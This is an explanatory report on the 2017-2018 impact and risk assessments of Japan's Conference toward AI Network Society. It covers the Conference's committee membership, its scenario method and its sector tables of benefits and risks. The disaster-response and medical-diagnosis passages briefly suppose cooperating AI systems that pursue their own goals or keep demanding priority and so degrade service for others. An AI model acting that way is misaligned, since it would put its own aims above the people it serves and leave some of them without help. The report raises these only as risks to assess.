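# The impact and risk assessments of Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society, 2017 and 2018

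## Who carried out the assessment, and why?

The Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議) is an expert body that Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened in October 2016 to study how AI systems connected to one another over networks might affect people, firms and public bodies. By July 2018 it had produced two sets of non-binding principles, one for AI developers and one for users, and an assessment of the possible benefits and harms of connected AI. Members imagined how AI might be used in specific settings, such as disaster response, health care and farming, and considered the possible effects. A smaller group within the Conference, the Committee on Impact and Risk Assessment, did most of this work.

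### From study group to Conference

The ministry had started earlier in 2016 with a study group on AI networking (ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議). Its two subcommittees met in private. The one on the economy first met on 9 February, according to the study group's minutes, *第１回 経済分科会 議事概要* (2016). The one on society and human beings first met the next day, according to *第１回 社会・人間分科会 議事概要* (2016). On 15 April the study group published an interim report with eight draft principles for AI research and development.

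Two weeks later, on 29 and 30 April 2016, Japan hosted the information and communications ministers of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, handed out the eight principles and proposed that the G7 countries lead a discussion of guidelines for AI developers, with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A ministry official, Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, described the intended result as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". The other countries agreed to the discussion, but the eight principles remained a draft for it.

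Japan now had a text to develop for the OECD and the G7. The ministry reorganised the study group into the Conference, which first met on 31 October 2016. Takaichi gave the opening remarks, according to the minutes (Conference, 2016). The Conference's brief covered the social, economic, ethical and legal questions that AI networking raises across society. In practice, it started by drafting guidelines for developers and assessing how AI networking would affect each sector.

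Osamu Sudoh, a University of Tokyo professor who had led the study group, chaired the Conference. The Conference's 2017 report lists 34 members, plus four senior academics as advisers. Many of the members were professors, but they also included the presidents of NTT Data, Hitachi and Microsoft Japan, the chairmen of NEC and Fujitsu, and a Google policy director.

### What "AI networking" means

The Conference used "AI networking" to mean the process by which AI systems connect, through the internet or other networks, to each other and to other kinds of system. Its second report, *報告書２０１８* (2018), defines AI software broadly, as any software that can change its own outputs or program by learning while in use. An AI system is anything that contains such software, for example a robot or a cloud service. The Conference mainly had the specialised systems of the day in mind, though it left room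 for general-purpose AI.

The study group had divided the process into four stages, and the Conference kept them:

1. A single AI system connects to a network but does not coordinate with other AI systems. It may run in the cloud or draw on a network of sensors. The Conference thought this was already happening in many parts of society.
2. Several AI systems form a network and cooperate with each other.
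3. AI networks that include sensors and actuators (devices, such as motors, that act on the physical world) join up with human bodies and brains and extend what people can physically do. In 2018 the Conference added that this need not involve implanted chips.
4. AI networks spread through the whole of society and coexist with people. AI systems work seamlessly with each other and with human beings, and human beings work with each other through the same networks.

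The Conference used the stages as a reference point for judging effects, and they did not have to occur in a strict order. The third stage could come before the second, and by 2018 the Conference also thought that a society might reach the fourth without passing through the third. The step from the first stage to the second mattered most for the assessment, since the 2017 study of ten use cases looked at each setting as it would be before and after its AI systems began to cooperate.

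The Conference studied networks of AI systems, though most people worry about particular systems, such as a car or a diagnostic program. It explained why in *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), the draft of its first report. Once AI systems are on a network, their effects, good or bad, grow larger and can spread instantly over any distance. The study group had already seen how harm could spread when it wrote some trial scenarios about robots, in which a security breach or a loss of control in one machine could cause the same problem in others. Tsuchiya pointed out a diplomatic reason too, which is that networks carry AI services across national borders, so no country can deal with the problems alone.

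Because AI on a network usually reaches its users as part of a larger information system, the Conference also decided to consider the risks of the AI and the system together, not only those peculiar to AI. This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell how much of a given risk the AI has added. Hacking, dropped connections and leaked personal data, for example, all count as risks of AI networking, though they would exist without AI.

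The Conference hoped to reach a "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会), an idea it inherited from the study group. In such a society, people stay at the centre, use AI networks on their own initiative, and pool their wisdom. The Conference used "wisdom" to mean the human ability to imagine how society should be and to solve the problems on the way there.

### The Committee

The Conference divided its work between two committees. One, on R&D principles, prepared the guidelines for developers. The other was the Committee on Impact and Risk Assessment (影響評価分科会). The Conference's operating policy for this committee, *影響評価分科会運営方針（改）*, directed it to assess the effects and risks of AI networking in each field of society and the economy, and to take up any related social, economic, ethical or legal question not assigned to the other committee.

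Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at the University of Tokyo's Graduate Schools for Law and Politics, chaired the Committee. Takehiro Ohya, a professor in the Faculty of Law at Keio University, was deputy chair. The chair of the Conference picked them both.

The Committee had 34 members at the time of the 2017 report. Three were practising attorneys, and several others taught law. Other members included economists from the University of Tokyo, Keio and Komazawa, a sociologist, and AI and robotics researchers from bodies such as RIKEN, the national research institute. NEC, IBM Japan and Microsoft Japan each sent their chief technology officer, Google sent an executive responsible for public policy, and Fujitsu sent an executive officer. Two members came from groups closer to ordinary users: the secretary-general of an association of internet users, and Noriko Kondo, who ran a society concerned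 with technology for older people.

Many of the Committee's members already knew the subject and each other. Going by surnames, 15 of the 21 members who attended the study group's two subcommittee meetings in February 2016 later sat on the Committee. Twenty of the Committee's 34 members, including Shiroyama and Ohya, also belonged to the committee on R&D principles. Because of this overlap, findings about risk could reach the people drafting the guidelines without much formality.

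The list's weakness is that few members would use AI in the settings under study. Judging by members' posts, nobody worked in a hospital, on a farm, or for a fire service or local government, although the Committee later wrote scenarios about health, agriculture and disaster response. The companies on the list mostly sold AI. One exception was Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, represented by a director named Itagaki. The Conference's *影響評価分科会 第２回 議事概要* (2017) records that Itagaki joined in January 2017 together with Google's representative, but Itagaki's name is missing from the list in the 2017 report.

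Observers made up for some of this, at least on the government side. Cabinet Office officials came regularly, and the industry and education ministries also sent people. Four public research and funding agencies, including RIKEN, sent observers too, as did the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon, an industry group running its own project on how AI systems might negotiate and cooperate.

### Five meetings

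The Committee met five times before the 2017 report. These were among the fifteen meetings that the Conference and its two committees held from October 2016 to June 2017. At the first, on 10 November 2016, the Committee settled its procedures and heard talks from a Cabinet Office official, an NEC executive, a member who studied information technology and a consultant from the Nomura Research Institute, according to the Conference's *影響評価分科会 第１回 議事概要* (2016). It met again on 23 January and 20 February 2017, and a fourth time in the spring. The Conference's *影響評価分科会 第５回 議事概要* (2017) summarises a talk that the attorney Takafumi Ochiai gave at the fifth meeting, on 30 May, about the European debate on who should pay when a robot causes damage.

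The February meeting, which lasted an hour and a half, gives the best idea of how the Committee worked. The ministry's secretariat presented the use cases and scenarios for the preliminary assessment and a proposed division of society into fields. Then 14 members commented in turn on what was missing or badly worded. This suggests that the members acted more as reviewers than as authors, since a group of this size could not have written ten use cases in a few afternoons.

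At the start of the same meeting, the secretariat reported that a member named Maruyama had asked to step down. The Conference's minutes, *影響評価分科会 第３回 議事概要* (2017), give only the surname, with no employer or reason. Maruyama is not listed among those present at the first two meetings or among the members in the 2017 report. Nothing in these records links the departure to a disagreement over the assessment.

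### Joint sessions in 2017 and 2018

After the first report, the Conference shifted its focus from the people who develop AI to the people who use it. In October 2017 it replaced the committee on R&D principles with the 環境整備分科会 (roughly, "committee on preparing the environment"). Susumu Hirano, who had chaired the old committee, also chaired the new one. From then on, the new committee and Shiroyama's met together. Forty-one members or their stand-ins attended the first joint session on 6 November 2017, according to the Conference's *環境整備分科会・影響評価分科会 合同分科会（第１回） 議事概要* (2017).

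The merger suited the task because the Conference wanted to advise users and data providers on what to watch for, and first needed the assessment to show how they would be using AI. The two committees held five joint sessions before the draft of the 2018 report went out for public comment in June, and a sixth afterwards.

The Conference also partly made up for the gap in its membership. Between January and April 2018 it questioned 17 organisations about self-driving vehicles, medicine, hiring and staff appraisal, finance, and the automation of factories and back offices. Most were businesses already working with AI, but some were public agencies and trade associations. The Conference withheld their names and answers on the grounds that publishing them would expose the organisations' business plans. The 2018 work probably rests on better knowledge of practice than the 2017 work, but outsiders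 cannot check which parts came from the hearings and which the members imagined.

### Why benefits as well as risks?

The scenario method came from the study group's final publication, *報告書2016 ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016). In what they called a trial, the group's members applied the method to robots, and all of those scenarios were about something going wrong. They wanted people from each sector of society to join in, and the collection of scenarios to grow and change as AI networking advanced.

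Elsewhere in the same report they had written at length about what people might gain: freedom from labour, work unrestricted by place or language, and support for disabled and older people. They had also argued that the government needed ways to measure whether AI networking was making people better off. But the gains concerned society in general and the harms concerned robots, so nobody could weigh one against the other to decide whether a given use of AI was worth having. Once the Conference extended the scenarios from robots to whole sectors, as the study group had asked, it made sense to put gains and harms into the same scenario.

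Shiroyama (2017), in *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響・リスクの評価*, gave a theoretical basis for assessing benefits as well as risks. At a symposium that the ministry held in March 2017, Shiroyama presented the Committee's work as a case of technology assessment, the practice of surveying the wide effects of a technology on society and reporting them to citizens, firms and politicians. Technology assessment covers benefits by definition, and some effects are both good and bad. Shiroyama's example was the loss of jobs, which is a gain in efficiency for the employer. The guidelines were another reason to include both, because one of their basic aims was a balance between the benefits and risks of AI networks.

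In its reports, the Conference used "impact" (インパクト) to mean mainly good effects, and "risk" for other effects. The word 影響 in the Committee's Japanese name covers both kinds of effect.

Shiroyama's definition of technology assessment requires an independent and unbiased position, but the Committee worked for a ministry that wanted AI networking to succeed. The Conference's Japanese name contains the word for "promotion" (推進), which the English version softens to "toward", and the Committee's operating policy describes its work as part of promoting AI networking throughout society. Shiroyama seems to have been aware of the difficulty, since the slides call for a "moderate distance" from policy and some freedom to look beyond one ministry's responsibilities. The Conference had also settled on non-binding guidance, and explained in 2018 that legislation might discourage AI development and use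 while both were at an early stage. All this is a reason to be a little more sceptical of the benefits it identified, but it doesn't make the risks any less real.

### The reports in order

- 15 April 2016: the study group publishes its interim report, with the eight draft principles that Takaichi takes to Takamatsu.
- 20 June 2016: the study group publishes *Report 2016*, with the robot scenarios.
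- 14 June to 7 July 2017: the Conference invites public comment on its first draft report.
- 28 July 2017: the Conference publishes *Report 2017*, with the preliminary assessment of ten use cases, the first three fields of the field-by-field assessment and the Draft AI R&D Guidelines.
- 12 to 26 June 2018: the Conference invites comment on its second draft.
- 17 July 2018: the Conference publishes *Report 2018*, with three more fields, an outlook on how cities, rural areas, homes and firms would use AI, and the Draft AI Utilization Principles.

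## How did the Committee build and judge its scenarios?

For its preliminary assessment, the Committee built scenarios from ten settings in which people might use AI, asking what would change once the AI systems there began to cooperate. For its field-by-field assessment, it started from the user, divided life into twelve fields, and asked what would change once AI systems connected across industries and services. It listed the results of both assessments in tables of benefits and risks, but did not estimate how likely or serious each one was. In 2018 the Conference gave up, for the time being, on measuring such effects.

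### Ten use cases

The Committee did the preliminary assessment to help with the Draft AI R&D Guidelines. According to the Conference's 2017 report, someone had pointed out that the principles for developers should be based on a concrete picture of how people would use AI. The Committee therefore looked for examples of benefits that grow when AI systems work together, and of risks to things like security and privacy.

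The Committee drew most of its use cases from existing studies by AI100, a long-running Stanford University project on the effects of AI; a Cabinet Office panel on AI and human society; and the Council on Competitiveness-Nippon. Its own members suggested others. The ten use cases were disaster response, mobility (vehicles), health, education and training, retail and logistics, manufacturing and maintenance, agriculture, finance (lending), public services and infrastructure, and daily life.

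Each use case had two stages, before and after its AI systems began to cooperate. The Conference defined the second stage as the one in which users' benefits "increase dramatically", and then reported, as a lesson from the scenarios, that cooperation between AI systems brings larger benefits. The scenarios give concrete examples of what those benefits might be, but they aren't evidence that cooperation brings larger benefits, because the Committee assumed this from the start.

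### Twelve fields

The 2016 study group had divided society into 16 areas, ten of them related to industry. In a paper for the Committee's meeting of 20 February 2017, the secretariat proposed starting from the users instead, and sorted them into individuals, the public sector and industry. It divided each group into fields, based on the parts of a person's life for individuals, the public interest for the public sector, and the flow of trade for industry.

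The secretariat chose the fields by combining forecasting, which follows current trends forward, with backcasting, which starts from an assumed future and works back to what matters now. For the forecasting, it followed the development of information technology forward to its effects on society. The secretariat also expected AI networking to tie businesses, public services and households together in ways that today's industries don't reflect. For the backcasting, it assumed that these complicated ties already existed and drew up fields that would still make sense among them. Health, for instance, takes in medicine but also farming, transport, housing and insurance.

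The secretariat also attached social needs to each field. It took them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, recent G7 and G20 declarations, and the Japanese government's strategies.

| Users | Field | Examples of the social need | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector | Town planning | Sustainable cities | 2017 |
| Public sector | Administration ("public governance" until 2018) | Less corruption, sound public finances | 2018 |
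| Public sector | Crisis management | Resilient infrastructure | Still to come in July 2018 |
| Individuals | Health | Long and healthy lives | 2017 |
| Individuals | Mobility | Transport for an ageing population | 2018 |
| Individuals | Housing | Use and renovation of existing homes | 2018 |
| Individuals | Education and learning | Lifelong learning | Still to come in July 2018 |
| Individuals | Work | Decent work, opportunities for women | Still to come in July 2018 |
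| Individuals | Property | Better pensions | Still to come in July 2018 |
| Individuals | Hobbies and entertainment | Use of cultural and artistic resources | Still to come in July 2018 |
| Industry | Goods | Productivity, sustainable farming and energy | 2017 |
| Industry | Money | An open and robust financial system | Still to come in July 2018 |

This assessment also had two stages, but its first stage is roughly the second stage of the preliminary assessment. In the first stage, AI systems cooperate within one domain. In town planning, for example, sensors detect a fault in a bridge and robots repair it. In the second stage, the systems connect across domains, so a city could also use the data on ageing bridges to plan for earthquakes.

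### What counted as an impact or a risk

The Committee used the same definitions in both assessments. Something counted as an impact if AI made it possible for people to do what had been impossible or difficult, or if it made an activity more efficient or more accurate. The Committee admitted three kinds of risk:

- new risks, which arise only because people use AI;
- risks that are greater with AI than without it;
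- risks that are smaller with AI than without it, but where an accident could still do fairly large or widespread harm.

The third kind is a sensible addition. Self-driving vehicles, for example, might crash less often than human drivers but could still all fail at once. But someone has to judge how large the harm would be before including such a risk, and the Conference gave no threshold beyond "fairly large".

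The secretariat's February paper included a template for the field-by-field tables, with space to record who would cause each risk, whom it would affect, and whether it was new, greater or smaller. The town-planning and disaster-response tables in the 2017 report have none of these entries, so readers can't tell whether the Committee thought an AI system would make more or fewer mistakes than people do now.

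The definitions did not make clear how to classify mixed effects such as job losses. An early version of the manufacturing table, in Shiroyama's slides of March 2017, lists a need for fewer workers as an impact, alongside higher efficiency and better quality.

### Disaster response, before and after

The disaster-response case is the one that the Conference chose to print in full in the main text of its 2017 report. The table for the first stage, in which each system works alone, contains the following:

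| Use | Impact | Risk | What to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system reads a survivor's location and vital signs from a phone or wearable device, and calls for rescue as the person's condition changes | Rescuers find and save people sooner | The system misjudges the situation and doesn't call for a rescue that someone needs | Risk of harm to life and body |
| Drones with cameras search for survivors and call for rescue | Rescuers can save people whom human searchers would struggle to find | Delays, a broken connection or hacking stop the drones from working | Operation of the communications network |
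| A system estimates the health of people in shelters and gives them advice | People are less anxious and keener to rebuild, and diseases spread less | The system lacks important information about someone and gives advice that harms their health | Effects on life and body |

In the second stage, the systems combine information on survivors, damage and supplies, and simulate in real time what each place has and needs. They propose how to share out rescue teams, which routes ambulances and supply vehicles should take, and which shelters should get which supplies. If people also hand over the decision, the systems can carry out the plan themselves. The benefit in each case is that the whole operation can adapt as conditions change.

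The Committee listed three risks for this stage. People who do not use AI systems might not be rescued, or might have to wait unfairly long. Some AI systems might pursue their own goals and make excessive demands, making the whole operation work badly. The systems might also make poor decisions because of false rumours. The Committee wanted corresponding evaluations of the danger to life, the effect on shortages and surpluses of supplies, and the probability that the systems would misread the situation.

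Cooperation between systems changes the kind of harm as well as the amount. In the first stage, people suffer when a system makes a mistake or breaks down. In the second, they could suffer even when everything works as intended, because the systems influence who gets help first and may have no data on someone without a phone. Developers who tested each system separately would probably miss this, so comparing the two stages was useful here.

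The rest of the table lists possible responses. Under risk management, the Committee suggested deciding in advance how much error to accept in a prediction, which decisions people may leave to AI and under what conditions, and how the various systems will exchange data. Under risk communication, it suggested regular discussions among everyone involved before any disaster, and a separate arrangement for communicating during one. These suggestions are reasonable, but a fire service would still have to work out every detail. For example, the Committee did not propose any decision that should always stay with a person.

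The Committee was still revising the table in the spring. In Shiroyama's March slides, the third risk of the second stage was that failures would make people trust AI systems less. The final version lists the false rumours instead, but loss of trust remains in the town-planning table as something to evaluate.

### What the members objected to

Some of the best criticism of the method came from the Committee's own members. The minutes of the February 2017 meeting record their comments but no replies, so the later documents are the only evidence of how the Committee responded.

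Commenting on the choice of fields, Noriko Kondo asked for more on care for older people at home, and another member, Ema, asked for childcare to be included. Yamamoto, who worked on labour economics, wanted the public governance field to cover social security and income redistribution as well as tax. Nakanishi found too little about trade between businesses. Three weeks later, Shiroyama's slides included all of these topics.

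Yamamoto also asked the Committee to note whether each use case would increase or decrease jobs. The disaster-response table doesn't cover this, but the town-planning table has a section on jobs and a new column for the damage a risk would cause if it came true. Yamamoto's other request, for a view of inequality across society, was harder to meet because each table covers only one use.

Ema wanted to know when the events in the scenarios were supposed to happen. The town-planning scenario came with a diagram giving a rough timeline from the 2020s to the 2040s, but the disaster-response scenario has no dates.

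Two members, Kurosaka and Ochiai, thought the two stages left out the period in between. Some regions would adopt AI networks earlier than others, and AI systems would work alongside people who did things the old way. Ochiai expected this mixture to come first. The Committee kept its two stages, but the Conference added the problem to its list of points for future work. One of its examples was a traveller whose AI system suddenly stops working when the traveller reaches a region that has not adopted the technology. This only partly answers the objection, because the mixed period might last for decades and the Committee wrote no scenario about it.

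Watanabe pointed out that the scenarios covered the risks of using AI but not the risks of doing without it. This was a fair objection, and the published disaster-response table still doesn't address it. The definitions of risk compare a world with AI to one without, so the Committee needed some account of the world without AI. For example, nobody can judge whether the drones are worth their risks without at least a rough estimate of how many survivors rescuers fail to find today.

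Watanabe also asked whether "user" meant someone who uses an AI system or someone who receives a service from a business that uses one. In 2018 the Conference separated the two and added third parties who might be affected by other people's use of AI.

Ohya, the deputy chair, objected to confusing the cause of a risk with responsibility for the damage. A user might cause an accident for which the manufacturer should pay, and Ohya worried most that victims might find nobody was liable. Another member, Fukui, proposed keeping cause, result and responsibility separate. This may be why the Committee dropped the template's entry for who causes each risk, though the minutes don't confirm it. In the town-planning table, the Committee noted only that the division of responsibility after an accident would be an issue.

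In most of the scenarios, people have a fixed goal and AI helps them reach it in the best way. Inaba raised a more fundamental objection by asking at what point such help becomes joint decision-making, and at what point the AI takes the lead. In the disaster-response case, for example, the "best" use of ambulances depends on whether the aim is to save the most lives, reach the worst injured first, or treat every district equally, and someone must choose that aim first. The Committee's advice to settle in advance which decisions people may leave to AI applies here, but the table presents the best plan as something for the systems to calculate.

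Some requests for changes did not make the scenarios more useful. In the lending scenario, a customer's health could affect a loan. Itagaki, the director from Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, wanted the Committee to rewrite this, arguing that a bank that cared about its customers would never consider refusing to lend to people in poor health. Itagaki knew the business better than most people in the room, but a risk assessment should cover practices that respectable firms say they would never adopt.

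In the March slides, Shiroyama warned more generally that the result of an assessment depends on where the assessors draw the boundaries of the technology and its effects. Shiroyama also called for several scenarios, because both the technology and the kind of society people want are uncertain. But the disaster-response and town-planning scenarios each follow a single path, in which AI systems become increasingly connected. Neither has a version in which the systems fail to connect or one company runs them all. A drawback of backcasting here is that the fields themselves depend on the future the secretariat assumed.

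### Examples without probabilities

The Conference warned in both reports that the impacts and risks listed were only some typical examples, so the absence of a risk from a table doesn't mean the Committee ruled it out. The Committee also left three general risks out of the individual tables because they applied to every use case.

The Conference also included some uses that would be difficult under existing rules, because it wanted to find out which rules might need to change. In its 2018 report, it added that some uses were beyond the technology of the day, and that anyone putting them into practice would have to consider the cost. This approach is a good way to find legal obstacles early, but it can give a use that was nearly ready the same weight as one that might never be possible or affordable.

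A bigger problem is that nothing in the table measures risk. Its last column is headed "risk evaluation" but lists only things to evaluate. The disaster-response table lists the probability that the systems will misread a situation, but gives no figure. A reader can't use it to decide whether a missed call for rescue is more urgent than a false rumour.

Someone had asked the Committee to judge impacts and risks along fixed "axes". In its 2017 report, the Conference replied that the field-by-field assessment did this in part, but that it could hardly claim to have done enough. It promised to keep working on indicators, preferably ones that were measurable and comparable between countries.

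### The attempt at indicators

By 2018 the Conference was considering two sets of indicators, one for how far AI networking had advanced and another for the size of its impacts and risks. It hoped governments would use them to make policy, and it planned to start with the G7 countries. For this purpose it broadened its idea of impact to include harm to society, such as higher unemployment or lower average incomes.

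The Committee then set aside the indicators of impact and risk for the time being, saying it was extremely difficult to establish what had caused a given effect and to calculate how large the effect was. This is true of something like unemployment, which rises and falls for many reasons. The reason is weaker for the scenarios, because members could have ranked the risks as high, medium or low without statistics, which would at least have shown readers which ones worried them most.

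The Conference went ahead with indicators of how far AI networking had advanced, in three groups:

- Advance indicators would cover the conditions for AI networking, such as infrastructure. The International Telecommunication Union and the OECD already collected figures of this sort, and the Conference picked out candidates mainly by which countries the figures covered. It still had to gather the data, put them on a common scale and decide how much weight each should have.
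- Initial indicators would cover the first stage of AI networking, in which single AI systems connect to a network. The Conference found almost no statistics that it could compare between countries, and hardly any usable items.
- Main indicators would cover the second stage onwards, in which AI systems cooperate. The Conference postponed these because it knew of no examples of the second stage, and so had no useful data.

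If the Conference could not point to AI systems cooperating in this way in 2018, then the second half of every use case in the preliminary assessment was informed guesswork that nobody could check against experience.

The Conference planned to use questionnaires to fill the gaps in the first two groups. It also noted suggestions to add other items, such as shipments of graphics processors, the development of quantum computers and the spread of software-defined networking (controlling networks through software). Such figures would measure how well equipped a country was for AI, but not whether its people were better or worse off as a result.

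## What benefits and risks did the scenarios find in each sector?

In nearly every sector, the Committee expected AI networking to save labour and fit services more closely to each person's needs. It also expected much the same failures in every sector, with AI systems making mistakes, failing to work together or leaking personal data. The sectors differed more in how serious the consequences could be and in which workers would lose their jobs.

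### Town planning

The town-planning scenario covers five uses of AI. AI systems cooperate within one domain in the first three uses and connect several domains, such as public infrastructure, local government and retail, in the last two.

| Use | Benefit | Possible failure | Resulting harm | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and satellite photos reveal faults in roads, bridges and railways, and robots repair them | Safer infrastructure, and less dangerous work for people | The system misses a fault, the robots don't respond, or hackers steal the sensor data | Vehicles crash at the fault, or attackers use the data against the infrastructure | Fewer in inspection and repair, but also fewer emergency call-outs |
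| Traffic signals and suggested detours change with the traffic in real time | Less congestion, and a clear road for ambulances | Police, data companies and self-driving cars use different data formats or criteria | Signals fail, causing crashes or new jams | More at traffic information services and data providers |
| Cameras find lost children and others in difficulty, and a talking robot helps them; cameras also pick out suspicious people | Quicker help, fewer accidents and crimes | The system mistakes one person for another, no robot comes, or footage reaches third parties without consent | A child waits longer, or someone misuses the footage | Information-desk staff move to more valuable work |
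| The city plans maintenance and disaster protection from data on ageing infrastructure, and automatic patrols use smart meters to tell who is at home | Plans that suit the area, and safer homes | Biased data distort the plan, patrols neglect empty homes, or hackers learn who is out | The city pays to redo the plan, or criminals use the data | Fewer in city planning, patrols and checking on residents |
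| Cameras estimate people's age and sex and predict crowds, and AI systems adjust advertising, parking and shared buses | Less crowded shops, higher sales, lower carbon dioxide emissions | Advertising discriminates, or the parking system breaks down | Violations of human rights and privacy, worse congestion | More in shops and theme parks, fewer car-park attendants |

The Committee also expected all five uses to create jobs in training data, tuning and information security. It repeated the same statement for each use and gave no numbers, so its assessment doesn't show whether these jobs would make up for the ones lost.

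The Committee ranked this scenario's risks in the field-by-field assessment, but the main text of the Conference's 2017 report has only a summary of the scenario, with no ratings. The fuller tables in the Conference's draft appendix show whether each risk was new, greater, smaller or unchanged compared with life without AI. They also show whether the Committee rated the likelihood of each failure and harm, and the size of the harm, as small, medium or large.

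The Committee thought AI would reduce the risk of a crash at an unrepaired fault, and rated the remaining likelihood as small. It was more worried that someone would use stolen sensor data to attack infrastructure, which it rated as medium in likelihood and large in harm to society. Losing control of the traffic signals was a new risk, which it rated as unlikely but also large in harm. In the town-planning tables, every risk with a "large" likelihood concerns personal data, such as camera footage that reaches third parties without consent.

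Some of these ratings are hard to accept. The Committee rated the risk from camera footage as unchanged by AI, but software that recognises people makes footage much easier to search, and so more tempting to misuse. The tables don't include reasons for the ratings.

The camera table also omits what may be the worst result of a mistake, which is that guards stop and question an innocent person. The cameras are meant to detect suspicious people as well as lost children, and the Committee expected that they would sometimes identify the wrong person. But the only harms it listed from such mistakes were complaints and a child who waits too long for help.

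The main report's summary also makes the effect on jobs look better than the appendix does. For the first stage, it lists only new jobs and moves to better work, omitting job losses in inspection and repair.

### Health and goods

In the health scenario, AI suggests recipes based on a person's medical history and the food in the fridge. If a wearable device or camera detects that someone's health is getting worse, a self-driving car takes them to hospital. AI also draws up care plans, and robots help carry them out. Once the systems connect across domains, they order and cook the food, notify people of public benefits they could claim, and propose insurance based on medical and genetic data.

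The Committee expected AI to make missed emergencies and crashes on the way to hospital less likely, but it still rated the harm from a self-driving crash as large. The car might also arrive at a hospital with no free bed or no suitable doctor, so the Committee wanted the systems to check for both before the car set off.

The conference expected fewer jobs for bus and taxi drivers and for care workers, though it noted that care was short of staff and that robots could ease the burden on the remaining workers. It also listed companionship as a benefit, because robots could talk to lonely people.

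The scenario for goods connects manufacturing with transport and retail, or with transport and finance. The Conference expected job losses in stock control and arranging deliveries, while people who adjusted production lines could move to designing products and services. It thought everyone would gain more if many firms joined the network, but that small firms might not be able to afford to join.

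### Lending and manufacturing

The lending use case in the preliminary assessment shows how AI can help some borrowers and hurt others by telling good and bad borrowers apart more precisely. In this use case, described in the Conference's appendix, a bank's AI sets the terms of a loan using the customer's payment history and other data that suggest what sort of person the customer is. It can also predict a company's income, so a growing firm with no property to offer as security could still borrow. The Committee listed fairer assessment and better terms as benefits, and worse terms for more customers as a risk.

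In the second stage, several banks' systems make offers at once and the borrower's system scores them. The Committee worried that the systems would leave out factors that are hard to put into numbers, so that sound borrowers would not get loans. It suggested leaving customers room to choose between offers, though this would not help borrowers who receive none.

In the first stage of the manufacturing use case, AI runs production lines and finds defective goods within one company. The final table lists needing fewer workers as a benefit. In the second stage, companies share equipment and technology, and their systems adjust production across the companies and propose contracts to subcontractors. The Committee worried mainly about miscommunication between the systems and about impostors making false contracts.

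The manufacturing table does not mention competition. Elsewhere, the Conference's 2017 report warns that rival firms could end up coordinating their prices if they used the same AI system or connected their systems. The table would have been a natural place for this warning, since price coordination is an obvious danger when competitors plan production together.

### Administration, mobility and housing

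The three fields assessed in 2018 overlap heavily. The Conference's 2018 report connects public administration with housing, smart cities and work. It connects mobility with health care, deliveries and shopping, and it connects housing with medical care, services that check on residents, local government and finance.

Many of the risks had already appeared in 2017. Hackers could cause accidents, personal data could leak, and poorly coordinated systems could fail to find people the right service. The Conference also wanted companies to make active use of the travel histories and camera images that self-driving cars collect while taking care over privacy, but it did not explain how to do both.

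The Conference also warned about profiling, which means using data to infer what a person is like or will do. It said that the results could put people at an unfair disadvantage when they looked for a job, changed jobs or married, and that Japan should consider a safety net for them. This harm could occur without hacking or a malfunction, since even an accurate, lawfully obtained profile from one part of someone's life could be used against them in another. A safety net might help people afterwards, but it would not stop an employer from using the profile, and the Conference did not describe what it would consist of.

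### Fully automated driving

For its ecosystem outlook, the Conference imagined AI in cities, rural areas, homes and firms. It separated existing and near-term uses from those it expected in the medium term. It then chose five cases to study: fully automated driving, medical diagnosis, hiring and staff evaluation, insurance, and public administration.

The Conference expected four main benefits from fully automated driving:

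- People could use their travel time for other things.
- Older and disabled people could easily get to hospitals and shops.
- Nobody would have to drive lorries and coaches through the night.
- Rural bus companies that were short of drivers could keep their routes open.

Most of the risks the scenarios found for cars with AI concerned how the cars would interact and handle unexpected situations. Two cars might fail to coordinate which goes first when changing lanes or merging. An attack on one car's AI could spread through the network to others, and one company's weak security could cause accidents or disrupt traffic well beyond its own vehicles. A car might also fail to recognise an obstacle because its software was out of date or the situation was new to it.

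Finally, if nobody could reconstruct the AI's decision after a crash, it might be impossible to establish who was responsible. As the Conference noted in the same report, Japanese law already makes the owner or operator of a vehicle liable unless they can prove that they and the driver took care, that the victim or another third party was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. An injured person therefore doesn't have to explain why the car failed to brake. The explanation matters more to an owner or insurer trying to recover the money from the manufacturer.

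The Conference's table for the 2017 vehicle use case includes two other relevant risks. Drivers who rely on AI before cars are fully automated may stop paying attention. Once the AI systems cooperate, they may favour densely populated areas at the expense of people who live elsewhere or don't use AI. This second risk conflicts with the hope of saving rural buses, because a system designed to cut total waiting time would send vehicles to the cities first.

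A transport ministry panel, whose work the Conference summarised, assumed that highly automated cars would start to appear between 2020 and 2025. Roughly on that timetable, an amendment to Japan's Road Traffic Act took effect in April 2023. It allows vehicles to run without a driver, but only under set conditions and with a permit from the local public safety commission. These rules suit a bus on a fixed route better than a private car that can go anywhere, so the rural bus was the more realistic part of the scenario.

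### The other four case studies

The 2018 report details the other four cases only in an appendix, but the Committee had already considered similar uses in 2017.

**Medical diagnosis.** The Conference's preliminary assessment considered AI that compares a patient's symptoms with past cases and suggests a likely illness and treatment. The main danger was that a doctor would follow a bad suggestion and harm the patient. Once hospitals' systems worked together, one might also keep requesting priority for particular patients and make the service worse for everyone else. The Committee suggested telling patients about the AI and asking for their consent before using it.

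**Hiring and staff evaluation.** In the education use case, AI systems match people with jobs. The Committee hoped this would help more people find work and fewer leave it, but feared that career advice from AI would weaken people's judgement about what to do. In its 2017 report, the Conference left open how far employers should let AI decide whom to hire or how to rate staff.

**Insurance.** The Committee thought people might not accept the use of their medical history and genes to set the terms of insurance. But the summary table for the later health scenario lists only one risk of this use, that hackers steal the data. An insurer could also raise someone's premium because of a genetic test, which is a more predictable harm and doesn't require hacking.

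**Public administration.** AI could save people from filling in forms and looking up which benefits they can claim. People who did not or could not use it might miss out. The Conference's town-planning tables also list the risk that a city might be unable to answer a freedom of information request properly if nobody could explain its AI system's decision.

### Employment

The scenarios discuss jobs in relation to individual uses of AI. A separate part of the Conference's 2017 report covers jobs more broadly and relies heavily on a paper by Yamamoto, the labour economist on the Committee.

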